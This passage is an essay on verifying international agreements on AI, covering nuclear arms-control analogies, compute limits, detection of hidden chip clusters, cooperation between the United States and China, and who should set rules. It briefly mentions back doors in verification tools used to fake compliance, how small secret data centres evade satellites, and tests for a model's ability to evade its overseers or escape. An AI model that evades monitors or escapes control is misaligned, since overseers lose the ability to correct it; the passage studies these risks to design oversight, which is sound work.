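The lesson about accidents is awkward, because human control is the main thing the United States and China have agreed on. As for the lesson about experts, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports doubts about whether specialists in military AI are coherent enough as a group to do what nuclear experts did for the missile treaty. But the nuclear experts also had rival factions, so some disagreement need not stop AI specialists from doing the same.

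Fujimoto and Benz prefer nuclear precedents because the dangers are comparable in scale, the Cold War offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make the analogy useful in a lecture, but they aren't evidence that it holds.

Verification is harder for AI than it was for nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Researchers don't yet have a comparable way to examine an AI model and give experts on both sides conclusive evidence that it won't do something catastrophic.

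Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". People can learn from arms control how to think about inspections, secrets and doubt, but it can't show that rivals will want restraint. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, but a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to hold back. Daley's view seems the most defensible way to use the history.

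### Can anyone check a limit on AI training?

Most proposals would limit *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' work into confirming that a country's declared chips are doing what it claims and confirming that it has no large collection of undeclared ones.

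Six largely independent methods have been proposed for detecting violations of rules on AI. Three use hardware, namely security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. These three could start fairly soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the hardware.

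Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that most methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and leave cameras behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

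One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow external one could still serve customers, but would be nearly useless in a large training run.

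Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how small a secret site could be before outsiders would struggle to find it, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. Satellites can usually find it.
- A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.
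- A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive outside.

The first figure is based on a single test, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state actively hiding a site could probably conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

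A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger, so the treaty would depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory. That is more promising because a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced chips.

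Better training methods are making it harder to control AI by monitoring compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A site with 10,000 H100 chips running at typical training speeds could perform that many operations in roughly ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a fixed ceiling on training compute. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, which would have allowed all of these models, though only under licence. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

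Developers could instead agree on limits to what models can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that perplexity leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay under the limit and put its effort into that stage.

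A treaty could also restrict research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs on monitored computers for forbidden techniques and check the training data. These checks might catch a good deal of forbidden research, but they would also give inspectors a say in what scientists may investigate.

Even good instruments may not produce an agreement. Daley describes a feedback loop in the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who confirms that a training run was small may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. The inspected country therefore releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying. Better AI makes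 the loop worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

Daley thinks people can slow this loop but not break it. He suggests designing systems that let the inspected country see exactly what inspectors collected, and having both sides test them before their negotiating positions harden. He also considers a weaker bargain, in which each country declares large training runs in advance but accepts no cap. That seems more achievable, though it would give warning of a dangerous system without preventing one.

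*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a rehearsal. For example, American officials might ask a foreign buyer at short notice to return a particular chip, to show that the buyer still has it. This would test the methods, but only one country would be doing the checking, so it wouldn't test whether the United States would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

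### What rivals could work on together

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its permissive action links worked. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries gained from a lower risk of unauthorised explosions, and the Americans could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects in AI with the same advantages.

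"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" considers whether joint work on a subject would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. It rates verification research favorably because a method for confirming how much compute a training run used does little to improve the model. One side might hide a back door in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance, so the paper suggests developing them in public and paying people to find flaws. It also favors shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because they mostly write down what both sides already know.

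Shared infrastructure is riskier, since computers bought for safety research can train other models. Joint testing can be risky too, because testers need techniques that draw out a model's full ability, and those techniques may also improve products. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, drew out more of their ability and improved products. Guest and Williams would still share details of some tests, such as those for abilities that could help a model evade its overseers.

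By this measure, the American and Chinese governments are starting with one of the harder subjects, since Scott Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Their channel for reporting incidents is a safer choice, but they have yet to define an incident. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) adds that in September the channel seemed to be just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. The lack of staff matters because Bessent, as treasury secretary, may not be the best person to judge whether a model has escaped.

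### Who chooses the experts

Fadi Chehadé, who had called for an AI Pugwash in 2023, went further in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), proposing that no more than two dozen scientists write a framework for AI. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would enforce it only where necessary. The public would have to be sure that the scientists were free of commercial and political pressure. His model is Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, but he doesn't say who would choose the other members.

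Every method of choosing participants tried so far has had problems, whether communist governments chose the delegates, the Future of Life Institute chose its guests or the UN secretary-general drew up a list. A rule against financial interests would exclude nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model. Good intentions are also a poor test, because the company heads who backed the 2017 principles may well have meant them. Publishing what each participant stands to gain would be more useful.

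Most countries are also left out. Scher and colleagues' treaty would create an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, since a small council can act quickly. Other states could join later, and might face sanctions if they refused. This is realistic about power, but it would let two governments decide what researchers everywhere may study. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course is riskier. As one safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment that can also shut chips down.

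People who design institutions for AI often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence. Governments keep the final say over policy in both, whereas self-governance as practised at Asilomar gives much of that power to the experts.

The best argument for having scientists steer AI is that it protects freedom. Chehadé argues that governments and companies are the most likely to misuse AI, for surveillance, war or influence over the public, so neither should write the rules. Scientists who set sensible limits for themselves also give officials less reason to control research. Under official control in 1945, physicists couldn't lawfully tell the public what worried them about the bomb.

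Critics can object that people who create a risk shouldn't decide how much of it others must bear. Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but how high a chance is acceptable is a political question, as it was in the test-ban talks. A profession that answers both questions by itself protects its own freedom while exposing other people to the risk.

For AI, the critics have the stronger case. The biologists of 1975 were mostly publicly funded academics, but the people who could restrain frontier AI from inside mostly work for companies, so self-governance would largely protect those companies' freedom. Public control needn't be crude, since the citizens' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reached nearly the same conclusions as the experts. However, the biologists could describe their experiments openly, while a similar board for an unreleased AI model would need test results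 that the developer may want to keep secret.
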